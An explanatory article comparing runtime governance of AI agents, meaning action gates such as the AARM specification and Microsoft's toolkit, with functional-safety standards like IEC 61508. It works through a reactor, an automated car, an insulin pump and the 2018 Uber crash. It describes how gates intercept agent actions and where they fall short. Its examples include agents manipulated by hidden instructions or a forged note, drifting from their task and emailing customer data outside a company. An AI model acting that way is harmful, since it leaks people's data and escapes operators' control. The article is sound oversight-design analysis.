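# Safety standards for AI-controlled vehicles, medical devices and industrial plant, and how they relate to runtime governance of AI agents

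## What runtime governance and functional safety each try to prevent

Runtime governance and functional safety both aim to keep automated systems from doing damage. Runtime governance means checking an AI agent's actions while the system operates, and it developed around agents that work with databases, files and email. Functional safety is an older branch of engineering for equipment that can injure people. It is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. The two now overlap because AI has begun to control cars, medical devices and industrial plant. Several terms, including "risk", appear in both fields but don't always mean the same thing.

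### Runtime governance

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, which a language model chooses as it goes along. The agent can take different actions each time it performs the same task, so a developer has no single behaviour to verify in advance. The paper therefore proposes checking each action when the agent attempts it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies an action gate for this purpose, which is software that intercepts each action before it runs and then allows, blocks, changes or postpones it, or asks for further authorization.

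In software agents, the check guards against four problems. An attacker may manipulate the model into proposing harmful actions, often through instructions hidden in a document. The model may also drift from what the user asked for on its own. Credentials can be misused, since agents often have more access than their task needs. Agents can also leak data, for example by reading customer records and then emailing them outside the company.

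Kaptein and colleagues define good governance as completing as many tasks as possible, balanced against the legal, data-breach, reputational and other costs of running agents. They don't list physical injury separately, so it would have to count among the other costs. Their examples are a customer-service agent, a report that draws on a sales database, and two financial agents on either side of an information barrier. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act through physical machines, and proposes a layer between what the agent intends and what the machine does. The layer's functions include policy checks, monitoring, interruption, human override, and "rollback or recovery". Rollback is harder to picture for a car that has already changed lanes than for a database.

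### Functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) reproduces its basic definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Kaptein and colleagues instead use the probability that an action breaks a policy. This differs from the probability of harm because a policy violation may be harmless and the written policies may not cover every harmful action.

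A protection against a hazard counts as functional safety only if it has to respond correctly to an input. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) gives the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the windings get too hot is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

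A safety function is a specified action that puts or keeps equipment in a safe state when a given hazard arises. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. Those requirements describe the safety function. A separate risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, based on whether the operator would lose a hand or only be bruised if it failed, and whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. IEC 61508 defines four grades of dependability, called safety integrity levels.

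A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the risk from a given hazard is acceptably low. IEC 61508 ties every safety function to one specific hazardous event, and a state that is safe with respect to one event may be dangerous with respect to another. Reaching or keeping a safe state does not always mean switching the equipment off. Fowler notes that some safety-related systems keep equipment safe while it continues to do its job, and that others put it into a safer state even if this interrupts the job.

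### A reactor, a car and an insulin pump

An AI might adjust the set points of a chemical reactor, which are the target values for temperature and feed rate that ordinary controllers then hold. If the reaction gives off heat, the hazard is a runaway, in which heat speeds up the reaction and produces more heat until the pressure bursts the vessel. One safety function closes the feed valve when the temperature passes a limit. The safe state is a closed feed with the cooling still running. Closing the feed cuts off the supply of reactants and loses at most a batch of product. Shutting off the cooling as well would be unsafe, because the material already in the vessel goes on reacting.

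The safe state is harder to define for an automated car. One hazard is a collision with a pedestrian in its path, and the matching safety function brakes when an obstacle comes too close. The safe state is closer to "stationary and out of the traffic" than to "stationary", because a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and a level crossing is an even worse place to stop. The car may have to drive some distance to reach a safe place, perhaps using the same sensors that have just malfunctioned.

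The car also shows why counting failures is not enough. In 2021 the UK's Transport Secretary said that 85% of road accidents involve some human error and presented self-driving cars as a step towards safer journeys. Fowler calls this reasoning a non sequitur. Britain recorded 1,752 road deaths in the year to June 2019, but that figure leaves out the enormous number of accidents that drivers' skill prevented. An automated car replaces that skill as well as removing drivers' errors. Even if it never developed a fault, it could make the roads more dangerous by preventing fewer collisions than the driver did.

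The third system is an insulin pump that sets doses using readings from a glucose sensor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats such pumps as closed-loop devices, which its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes as devices that measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust a treatment in response. The pump has two opposite hazards, and FDA warned of both in a 2026 recall of a pump whose dose could change with its height relative to the infusion site. Too much insulin can cause very low blood sugar, seizure, coma or death, while too little can cause very high blood sugar, dehydration, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or death.

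The safety function for low blood sugar is to pause insulin delivery. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes how a pump with low-glucose suspension stops the background flow of insulin for up to two hours if the user ignores the alarms, then resumes at the programmed rate. The MiniMed 640G, a predictive version, acts earlier. It usually suspends delivery when the sensor reading is within 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) of the patient's low limit and the algorithm forecasts that it will be only 1.1 mmol/L (20 mg/dL) above that limit in half an hour.

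So the safe state for this hazard is "insulin paused", but it is safe only for a while. The British hospital guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* notes that people on pumps do not usually take long-acting insulin, so they have no backup when the flow stops. Ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis, can develop in four to six hours, according to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*.

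Two insulin pump recalls show that stopping a device can itself cause harm. MedTech Dive reported that Tandem Diabetes Care's Mobi pump could wrongly detect a motor problem, then halt insulin delivery and lose its connection to both the glucose monitor and the phone app. By 4 November 2025 the company had reported four serious injuries and no deaths, according to FDA. On some of the same company's t:slim X2 pumps, faulty speaker wiring could stop delivery, and FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* puts that recall in the agency's most serious category. These recalls rule out "when in doubt, stop" as a general rule for medical devices, though the notices do not establish how often such faults occur. FDA asks manufacturers to design a fallback mode, the state a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. It warns that a safe response for one group of patients may not be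 safe for another. For an insulin pump, the obvious candidate is to deliver insulin at the pre-programmed background rate and sound a loud alarm.

### Failures, attacks and the safety case

Functional safety classifies failures by their cause, because the remedies differ. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018) discusses the IEC 61508 wording, in which a random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can remove it. A valve sticking through wear is a random failure, and engineers can give it a rate. A wrongly specified temperature limit is systematic. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, quoting an ISO technical report, gives systematic failures a probability of 1 once their conditions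 hold. Redundancy can therefore help when a valve sticks, but not when a second controller has the same wrong limit as the first.

The distinction between random and systematic failures is not always clear. Morgan found the first definition incomplete, citing stray photons that flip a bit in memory. Language model failures can also look random, because a model's output can vary between runs of the same task. But no component has worn out, and only a change to the model or the system around it would remove the fault. A model's bad decision is therefore a systematic failure under the IEC definitions, as is a car's failure to recognise pedestrians in a particular light because its training data had no such examples.

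This scheme mostly excludes deliberate attacks. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1 requires engineers to consider security when they analyse hazards and risks. According to the scope statement in Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the series otherwise sets no requirements for malevolent action and refers readers to security standards. Runtime governance, by contrast, assumes that somebody may already have manipulated the agent. Research on agents shows a similar division. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agentic systems and found 61 mainly about safety. Of those, 23 concerned functional safety, 29 adversarial safety, and only nine both. These counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality.

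Suppose a forged maintenance note leads the reactor's AI to propose a dangerously high temperature set point. An action gate is meant to catch that proposal. The feed valve closes at its limit whether the cause is a forged note, a model error or a broken cooling pump, provided the forger cannot reach the valve's own controls. The gate can prevent harm earlier, but it only checks proposed actions, so it cannot catch a pump failure.

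Anyone who wants to operate such a reactor must persuade others that its protection is good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fowler's definition of safety assurance is similar. He adapted it from European air-navigation law and added the words "a compelling argument supported by the body of evidence", because confidence comes mostly from the results of safety work and much less from having done it. For the reactor, the argument would have to show that closing the feed prevents the runaway, and that the valve closes in time and dependably enough. A log of the set points that a gate refused could support part of the wider argument, but it is not evidence that the valve closes.

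### Laws, standards, specifications and reports

The documents that set these expectations differ a good deal in authority. The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation is legally binding and obliges manufacturers to keep watching their devices after sale. Mirto and colleagues contrast it with the non-binding official guidance that explains those duties. FDA likewise states that its own guidance is not binding and that "should" in it means a recommendation, not a requirement.

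A standard is a technical document that experts agree on through a standards body. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, says its International Standards provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. IEC calls its publications recommendations for international use and has no marking procedure to show that it approves a product. Even requirements worded with "shall" are binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract makes them so.

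A technical specification covers work that is still developing, or on which experts cannot yet agree. ISO publishes these for immediate use and feedback, and may later turn them into full standards. A technical report is only informative. It might contain survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art, but it sets no requirements, so a supplier who advertises compliance with one has promised very little. IEC's introduction to functional safety is a technical report. A document's type is not obvious from its number. The IEC 61511 package that IEC (2026) sells for the process industry contains five documents under one number, and two of them are technical reports.

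| System | Main standards family | What the family covers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | ISO 26262 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles |
| Insulin pump | IEC 60601 and ISO 14971 | Safety of medical electrical equipment, with a part on closed-loop controllers (IEC 60601-1-10); risk management for medical devices |
| Chemical reactor | IEC 61511 | Protective instrument systems in the process industry |

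ISO 26262 and IEC 61511 both adapt IEC 61508 to their own industries. IEC 61508's role as a common basis for other standards does not extend to medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, according to the catalogue entry from EVS (2010), the Estonian standards body. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is in force. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

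## How action gates for software agents work, and why they stop short of physical equipment

AARM specifies what an action gate must do and leaves vendors to build one. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) describes version 1.0, from February 2026, as a stable specification, with a second version planned. *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026) announced on 30 April that Vanta, a compliance software company, had handed the specification to the Alliance, an industry body for cloud security.

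### One email, step by step

In Errico's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize third-quarter sales for company leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email customer data to an address at a partner company. The user has permission to do both, so a system that checked each action separately would allow the email.

The gate must first intercept the email. AARM defines an action as "a discrete operation the agent requests against a tool", and records the tool, the operation, the parameters, the identities behind the action, the context and the time. The gate can be a proxy between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent, a monitor in the operating system's kernel, or a hook that the agent's vendor provides. A proxy misses any call that takes another route. A kernel monitor is the hardest to bypass, but it intercepts raw system calls and cannot identify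 one of them as "send an email", so it cannot satisfy AARM on its own.

The gate then adds context from the session. After each action, the stored context grows to include the action, its output and some derived signals, which AARM writes as Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}. One signal is the sensitivity of the data that the agent has read. Another, which AARM recommends but does not require, is "semantic distance", a measure of how far the agent has drifted from the request. The gate converts the request and the action into vectors that represent their meaning, then subtracts their cosine similarity from 1. The email in the example scores 0.72. AARM sets no threshold and requires each operator to calibrate one.

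The gate next checks the action against a policy, which maps the action and its context to a decision. Here, the policy denies any email to an outside address once the session contains personal data. Some rules apply regardless of context, such as a ban on deleting the production database, which no explanation from the agent can override.

AARM requires a gate to support five decisions. The right-hand column below, which is not part of AARM, applies them to a hypothetical agent whose job includes closing the feed valve of the overheating reactor from the previous section.

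| Decision | The email | The command to close the feed valve |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Goes out unchanged | The valve closes |
| Deny | Stays unsent | The feed keeps running |
| Modify | Goes out with changed parameters, such as a different recipient | The valve moves to whatever position the rule sets |
| Step up | Waits for a person to approve it | The feed runs until an operator answers |
| Defer | Waits until the gate has enough context | The feed runs until the gate has enough context or gives up |

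Finally, the gate writes a receipt with the action, context, identities, decision, reason and outcome. It signs the receipt cryptographically, so an investigator can detect tampering without access to the live system.

### Microsoft's toolkit and its 0.1 milliseconds

In April 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced an open-source implementation of similar ideas. The toolkit's seven packages include a policy engine, cryptographic identities for agents, and a kill switch. Microsoft says the policy engine completes 99% of its checks in under 0.1 ms.

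In June Microsoft added a module called the Agent Control Specification, which defines eight points at which to check an agent, from startup through each model call and tool call to shutdown. At each point, the program that hosts the agent passes a snapshot of the current situation to the policy engine, which can allow, warn, deny or escalate. The module keeps no memory between checks, so each check can use only the information the host puts in the snapshot.

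The 0.1 ms figure covers only the evaluation of rules. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says this is the whole overhead for a single agent in a single process. When several agents work together, verifying a signature adds 1–3 ms, a network round trip 1–10 ms, and the first handshake between two agents 10–50 ms. Microsoft tells users to expect 5–50 ms for each governed message between agents, and notes that real-time control loops typically need less than 10 ms. A car at 45 mph moves 2 mm in 0.1 ms and a metre in 50 ms.

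Two other omissions matter more for machinery. A 99th percentile puts no limit on the slowest check in a hundred, and a braking system has to meet its deadline every time. The figure also excludes the time a person takes to answer an escalated request. AARM has the same gap between its simple and sophisticated checks. Errico expects fixed rules to run in under a millisecond, but says computing semantic distance could add tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and leaves measuring these overheads to future work.

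### What the documents exclude

AARM doesn't rule out physical equipment. Its definition page, *What is AARM*, lists five areas as out of scope: model training, prompt engineering, the internals of agents, the implementation of tools, and infrastructure security. The full paper lists six threats that need other controls, including "physical or infrastructure-level attacks", but this means attacks on the hardware, network or hosting that the gate depends on. AARM defines an autonomous action as an AI decision with a real-world consequence and no continuous human intervention, which is broad enough to include a valve command. Its examples are all software operations: API calls, file writes, shell commands and network requests. The limits on using AARM for a reactor therefore have to come from its design.

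*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) is similar. Its list of exclusions covers security topics (model alignment, hardware attestation, side-channel attacks and denial of service) and does not mention bodily injury.

Microsoft states that governing physical AI is outside the toolkit's current roadmap. The toolkit has no force limits, safety interlocks or hardware kill switches, and no model of collision boundaries or of the physical world. Microsoft gives the example of a warehouse robot whose request to move to a location passes the policy check while a person is standing there. It recommends combining the toolkit with a dedicated robot safety system. A user had raised much the same gap on the project's issue tracker, adding that policies could not tighten a speed limit as an obstacle came closer, or limit the combined energy of a fleet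 of drones. The user was promoting a rival product that does these things, but Microsoft acknowledges the main point on its own page.

Model providers impose a different kind of restriction through acceptable use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes these from model cards, which also list out-of-scope uses but have no legal force. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, users agree not to use the model for the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", as part of a ban on activities that risk death or bodily harm. The Llama 4 policy contains the same clause, according to the copy at ScanCode LicenseDB. The clause has no exception for manufacturers with good safety evidence.

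Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) does not bar any industry as such, but instead attaches requirements to high-risk uses. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company says it has added controls, effective 12 November, for cases in which its model Claude takes physical actions autonomously. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, includes physical action among the high-risk uses and lists the requirements as human review, disclosure and "independent safety controls". A model generated that summary and nobody checked it, so a manufacturer should read the policy itself.

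These terms govern the model, and a manufacturer could switch models and keep the same gate. We can also learn little from them about whether the gate would work, which depends on several assumptions that usually hold for email but often fail for machinery.

### Continuous control

AARM assumes that an agent acts in separate steps and that a gate can stop each one. This assumption fits the reactor's AI reasonably well if the AI proposes a new temperature set point every few minutes. But the controllers that hold that temperature send faster commands, which never pass through the gate.

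Action gates are much less suited to direct control of a motor or a steering wheel. Errico suggests testing gates on sessions of 10 to 1,000 actions, and warns that sessions of several hundred actions already need a way to summarize the accumulated context. A controller that sends a command every 10 ms reaches 1,000 actions in ten seconds.

The operator could have the gate approve only the start of a movement, but a gate that approved "drive to bay 4" would not detect a person stepping into the aisle halfway there. Microsoft describes a similar limit with data feeds. The toolkit can check an agent's decision to subscribe to a feed, but it doesn't inspect the messages that follow, so it won't detect data that later goes stale.

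### Refusal as an unsafe action

AARM requires that a denied or deferred action have no effect on the target system. For a database, this is nearly the same as safety, because the records stay unchanged. Physical equipment, however, can keep changing after a command is blocked. If a gate denies the command to close the feed to an overheating reactor, it meets AARM's requirement, but the temperature keeps rising.

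The same problem arises when the gate itself fails. AARM forbids any fail-open mode, in which actions would proceed unchecked, and its definition page says that a gate denies actions when it cannot evaluate the policy. Errico mentions a fail-open option for gates built into an agent's code, but a system that used it would not conform to AARM. Denying actions is sensible when a gate protects customer records, because a failure then loses the company some work but leaves its data safe.

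If a gate between an automated car's software and its steering fails closed on a bend, the car receives no further steering commands. Failing open would restore the steering but remove the protection, so neither setting is acceptable. The car needs another controller that can take over and bring it to a safe place. An insulin pump likewise needs a way to return to its background rate. None of AARM's five decisions starts such a fallback. "Modify" comes closest, but it changes a command the agent has already proposed.

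Some of AARM's safeguards would make physical equipment less safe. If too many actions are waiting in one session, the gate must deny new ones, including any that would make the equipment safe. AARM also leaves denial-of-service attacks on the gate to other controls. An attack that stops an agent's office work would also stop corrections in a plant that relied on an agent to make them.

### The second that Uber's software waited

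Two of AARM's decisions, step up and defer, rest on the idea that waiting is safer than acting without enough information. A fatal crash shows that waiting can also be dangerous. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

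Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when suppression began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

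| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The classification switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the one-second hold began |
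| 0.2 | 40.5 | The hold ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

By rough arithmetic from these speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the hold began and covered about 19 m of that during the hold. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. Full braking at the start of the hold might therefore have stopped the car just in time, or at least made the impact much slower. But Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g, at which the car would need about 27 m to stop, even before allowing for the gradual build-up.

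The hold was therefore only one of the problems. NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Even after the hold ended, the software was designed not to brake fully unless it could avoid the crash altogether. NTSB found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later changed it so that the car would also brake to reduce the force of a crash.

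Uber's hold was part of the driving software and involved no language model. But like AARM's deferral, it paused an action to gather more information and relied on a person in the meantime. The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds. AARM denies the action by default when a deferral times out, which in this case would have meant no emergency braking. Uber's concern about false alarms was also legitimate, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily may be hit from behind. A good design has to weigh both errors against the time available, and a general rule to wait when in doubt doesn't account for that time.

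### A robot that needs 0.95 metres

The Uber software's model of the road was also wrong. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. It reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls this kind of problem a silent failure, in which the system approves an action based on a wrong or inadequate picture of the world and carries on as normal. The paper, written by the chief executive of the company STATE16, is a literature review with a worked example and does not test a real robot.

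In the example, a warehouse robot receives the instruction to move to a pallet and proposes to drive down an aisle at 1.2 m/s. Its stopping distance has three parts. The robot covers vτ before it reacts, where v is its speed and τ is the delay in perception and control. It then covers v²/2a while braking at a rate a. Or adds a fixed margin for safety. With a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, this gives:

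1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

Something blocks the robot's view, so only 0.8 m ahead is reliably clear. The robot should not move at that speed. By the same formula, about 1.04 m/s would be slow enough, so a gate could reduce the speed instead of refusing the movement.

An ordinary action gate can let through a robot command that is based on bad information. In Or's example, the map is out of date, or a pallet hides part of the aisle, and the planner proposes a shortcut. A check on the command's meaning finds nothing wrong, because the user asked the robot to move to a pallet and the request is not malicious. The low-level controller may accept the command too, because it relies on the same map. There has been no attack, and the agent has not drifted from its task, but neither the check nor the controller tests whether the robot's information is good enough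 for this particular movement.

AARM defers an action if a policy refers to context that the session doesn't contain. This rule doesn't cover context that is present but outdated, such as an old map. Microsoft's toolkit likewise depends on the snapshot that its host supplies.

Under the formula, every 50 ms of delay in the gate itself adds 6 cm to the robot's stopping distance, and an extra 167 ms would use up the whole 0.2 m margin. A semantic-distance check that takes a few hundred milliseconds would be too slow here unless the robot drove more slowly.

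### Undoing mistakes, and counting them

Runtime governance often includes some way to reverse an action. Microsoft's toolkit supports "compensating actions" for multi-step workflows, so the system can cancel an earlier step if a later one fails. Errico is more cautious in AARM, and gives irreversible effects, such as a sent email, as a reason to check actions before they run. That argument applies more strongly to machinery, because a controller can return a valve to its earlier position but cannot take back the reactant that has already gone in.

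Neither system provides a figure for how often its gate fails. AARM's test for interception is to set a rule that denies an action, submit that action, and confirm that it doesn't run and that a receipt appears. Passing this test shows that the mechanism works, but not how often the gate would miss an action in a year of operation, which is the kind of measure IEC 61508 uses for a safety function.

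The review for AARM's conformance label doesn't include that question either. According to Errico, an AI agent interviews the vendor for about an hour and requires a screenshot or document for every "yes", and people in the working group then make the final decision. Vendors also need a real production deployment and a recognized security certification. By the end of April 2026, three of the 42 companies that said they were building such systems had earned the label. The process seems well suited to catching exaggerated marketing, but it produces no failure rate.

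AARM also assumes that the operating system, network and hardware can be trusted. That is reasonable for a security specification, but functional-safety engineers expect hardware to fail eventually. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 tests of its toolkit and continuous automated testing with unusual inputs, which is evidence of careful software development. But Microsoft also warns that if a developer forgets to load any policies, the toolkit allows everything by default while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Under IEC 61508, this would be a systematic failure.

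The logs don't confirm that a command had its intended physical effect. Microsoft's audit trail records what the agent attempted and whether the gate allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. AARM's receipts include the outcome, but only as the tool reports it, so a receipt can show that the valve accepted a "close" command without any measurement of the flow.

### Adding physical limits to a gate

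A gate can enforce physical limits as well as permissions. AARM already requires the gate to check whether parameters fall within a permitted range, so an operator could reject every reactor set point above a chosen temperature. This limit would catch the forged maintenance note from the previous section and would be easy to add.

Or's proposal is more ambitious. Each limit, such as a minimum clearance or a maximum load, becomes a function of the action and the state of the world, and its value must not exceed zero. Because the state is not known exactly, the gate checks every state that fits the evidence and authorizes the action only if all the limits hold in all of them. As the sensors become less reliable, that set of states grows and the gate becomes stricter. Or also adds a fallback decision, such as a safe stop or a backup controller, which AARM lacks. Several research groups are building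 similar gates for robots, which a later section covers.

This answers much of the objection about the state of the world, provided the gate's evidence is sound. If the gate uses the same outdated map as the planner, both will make the same mistake. A fixed range may also allow a set point that is normally safe but dangerous when the cooling has failed. The gate would still need a guaranteed response time and a demonstrated failure rate.

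Even with all of that, the gate would check only what the agent proposes. For more than four seconds after Uber's car first detected the pedestrian, its software did not recognize an emergency, so there was no emergency braking for a gate to approve or refuse. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could act without a proposal from Uber's software, but Uber had switched both off while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, and Uber made the Volvo systems available again after the crash.

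## How IEC 61508 sets and checks a reliability target for a safety function

Before engineers design a safety function under IEC 61508, they decide how often it may fail. They must then show that the finished equipment meets that target. Action gates still lack this kind of evidence. The standard divides the engineers' work into 16 phases, from the first concept of a plant to its decommissioning.

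### From a hazard to a target

In the first two phases, engineers describe the equipment and its surroundings and set the scope of the analysis. They then look for hazards and estimate how often each could lead to an accident and how serious that accident would be. For the reactor from the previous sections, they might find that a loss of cooling can start a runaway reaction and burst the vessel. They turn such findings into overall safety requirements.

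The next phase, allocation, divides the required risk reduction among the available protections, some of which may contain no electronics. The reactor might have a bursting disc, a thin metal membrane that gives way under pressure and vents the vessel. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the cooling fails once in ten years, and that the company will tolerate a burst vessel no more than once in 20,000 years. The protections together can then be allowed to fail in only one runaway out of 2,000. If the disc fails one time in ten, the function that closes the feed valve can be allowed to fail one time in 200, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two failure probabilities in this way is valid only if the disc and the valve fail independently.

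IEC doesn't supply these inputs. IEC notes in its 2025 draft of Part 1 that the standard doesn't set a safety integrity level (SIL) for any particular function or prescribe a method for choosing one. Part 5 contains quantitative and qualitative example methods, which IEC (2026) describes as simplified illustrations. Two competent teams could therefore set different targets for the same reactor if they disagree about how often the cooling fails or how rare a burst vessel should be.

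### The two SIL scales

IEC 61508 has two scales because some safety functions act rarely and others act all the time. In the 2010 edition, a "low demand" function, such as the feed valve, has to act no more than once a year. For these functions, the standard uses the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that act more often, or that keep equipment safe continuously, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

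| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. The reactor's target of 5 × 10⁻³ is in the SIL 2 band.

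The smallest numbers in the table, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, are the lowest that anyone may claim for a single safety-related system. According to IEC's draft, they are the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and simpler ones may do better. The limits were the same in IEC's 1997 draft of the first edition, almost thirty years ago.

If a company wanted safety credit for an action gate that checks a command every few seconds, the right-hand column would apply. Even SIL 1 would require less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

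### One channel, tested once a year

Suppose the reactor's safety function consists of one temperature sensor, one logic unit and one valve, which together form a channel. A valve that has stood open for months may have seized without anyone noticing. The operator therefore runs regular proof tests, in which a technician tests the function and repairs any hidden faults.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T the time between tests. At a time t after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is about λt. It climbs from zero to λT just before the next test, so its average is half of that. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour (one failure in 114 years) and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), this gives:

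average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³

The result is in the SIL 2 band and just under the reactor's target of 5 × 10⁻³. If the operator tested only every two years, the result would double to 8.8 × 10⁻³. That would still be in the SIL 2 band but would miss the target, so engineers need to check the number as well as the band.

The same channel would get a lower SIL in a machine that relied on it every day, because its rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour is at the lower limit of the SIL 1 band on the high-demand scale.

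The short formula assumes a constant failure rate, instant repairs and a test that finds every fault. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives a fuller version that allows for repair time and for faults that the equipment detects itself. Repair time hardly matters in this example, since an eight-hour repair would add only 8 × 10⁻⁶.

Incomplete tests matter much more. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) include "residual" failures, which a proof test misses. A technician might confirm that the valve moves, for example, without checking that it shuts off the flow. If the yearly test finds 90% of hidden faults and the rest remain until an overhaul after ten years, the average becomes:

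0.9 × (10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2) + 0.1 × (10⁻⁶ × 87,600 ÷ 2) = 8.3 × 10⁻³

A 10% gap in the test nearly doubles the probability of failure and puts the reactor over its target.

### Why a second channel helps less than it seems to

The engineers could add a second sensor, logic unit and valve, so that either channel could stop the feed on its own. If the channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed by time t would be about (λt)². The average over the test interval would be (λT)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 band.

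Real channels share causes of failure. The same sticky deposit may coat both sensors, or one technician may miscalibrate both on the same afternoon. Engineers represent such common-cause failures with a factor β, the fraction of dangerous failures that disable both channels together. With β = 5%:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

Common causes now account for about 90% of the total probability of failure, and the result is only in the SIL 3 band. Adding the second channel has cut that probability by a factor of 18, compared with about 170 if the channels were independent.

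| Arrangement | Independent failures | Common cause | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | – | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Two channels, either can act, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| Two channels, either can act, β = 5% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Three channels, any can act, β = 5% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Three channels, two must agree, β = 5% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

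A third identical channel barely changes the total. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because Part 6 has a table for adjusting β when there are more than two channels, but the money would probably be better spent on reducing β. Sensors that work on different principles, separate cable routes, or different technicians for the two channels would help.

The last row of the table shows a common way to deal with false alarms. If any one of three channels can stop the feed, any one of them can also stop it by mistake. Requiring two to agree makes the system slightly less likely to act when it should, but a single faulty sensor can no longer shut the reactor down. Voting deals with false alarms from a single faulty channel without the one-second delay that Uber's software used for false alarms.

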